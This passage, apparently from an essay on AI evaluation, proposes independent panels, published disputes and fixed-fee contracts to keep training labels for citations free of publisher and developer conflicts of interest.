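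A developer could send disputed labels to a panel whose members work for neither the developer nor the publisher. The developer would pay the panel in advance and could not dismiss it over a ruling. The panel should also review a random sample of undisputed labels, because the publisher and the developer may both be content with the same error.

Publishing the disputes would let others see how the panel reasons and recalculate scores without the labels they distrust. Suzgun and colleagues released all the code, data and results of their BBC test, which allows this kind of check. The drawback is that later models may train on published labels. Developers can avoid this problem by publishing each set only after they stop using it.

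Contracts can remove some of the incentives. A publisher that Apple pays according to use would earn more if training taught Siri AI to cite it, so it should not also decide which citations are rewarded in training. A fixed fee for labels, agreed before any model is tested, avoids tying the publisher's pay to what the model cites. The fee should not depend on how many labels pass checking either, because the publisher would then lose money by reporting its own mistakes. The contract should also let the evaluator publish the archive's error rate, which the publisher might prefer to keep private.
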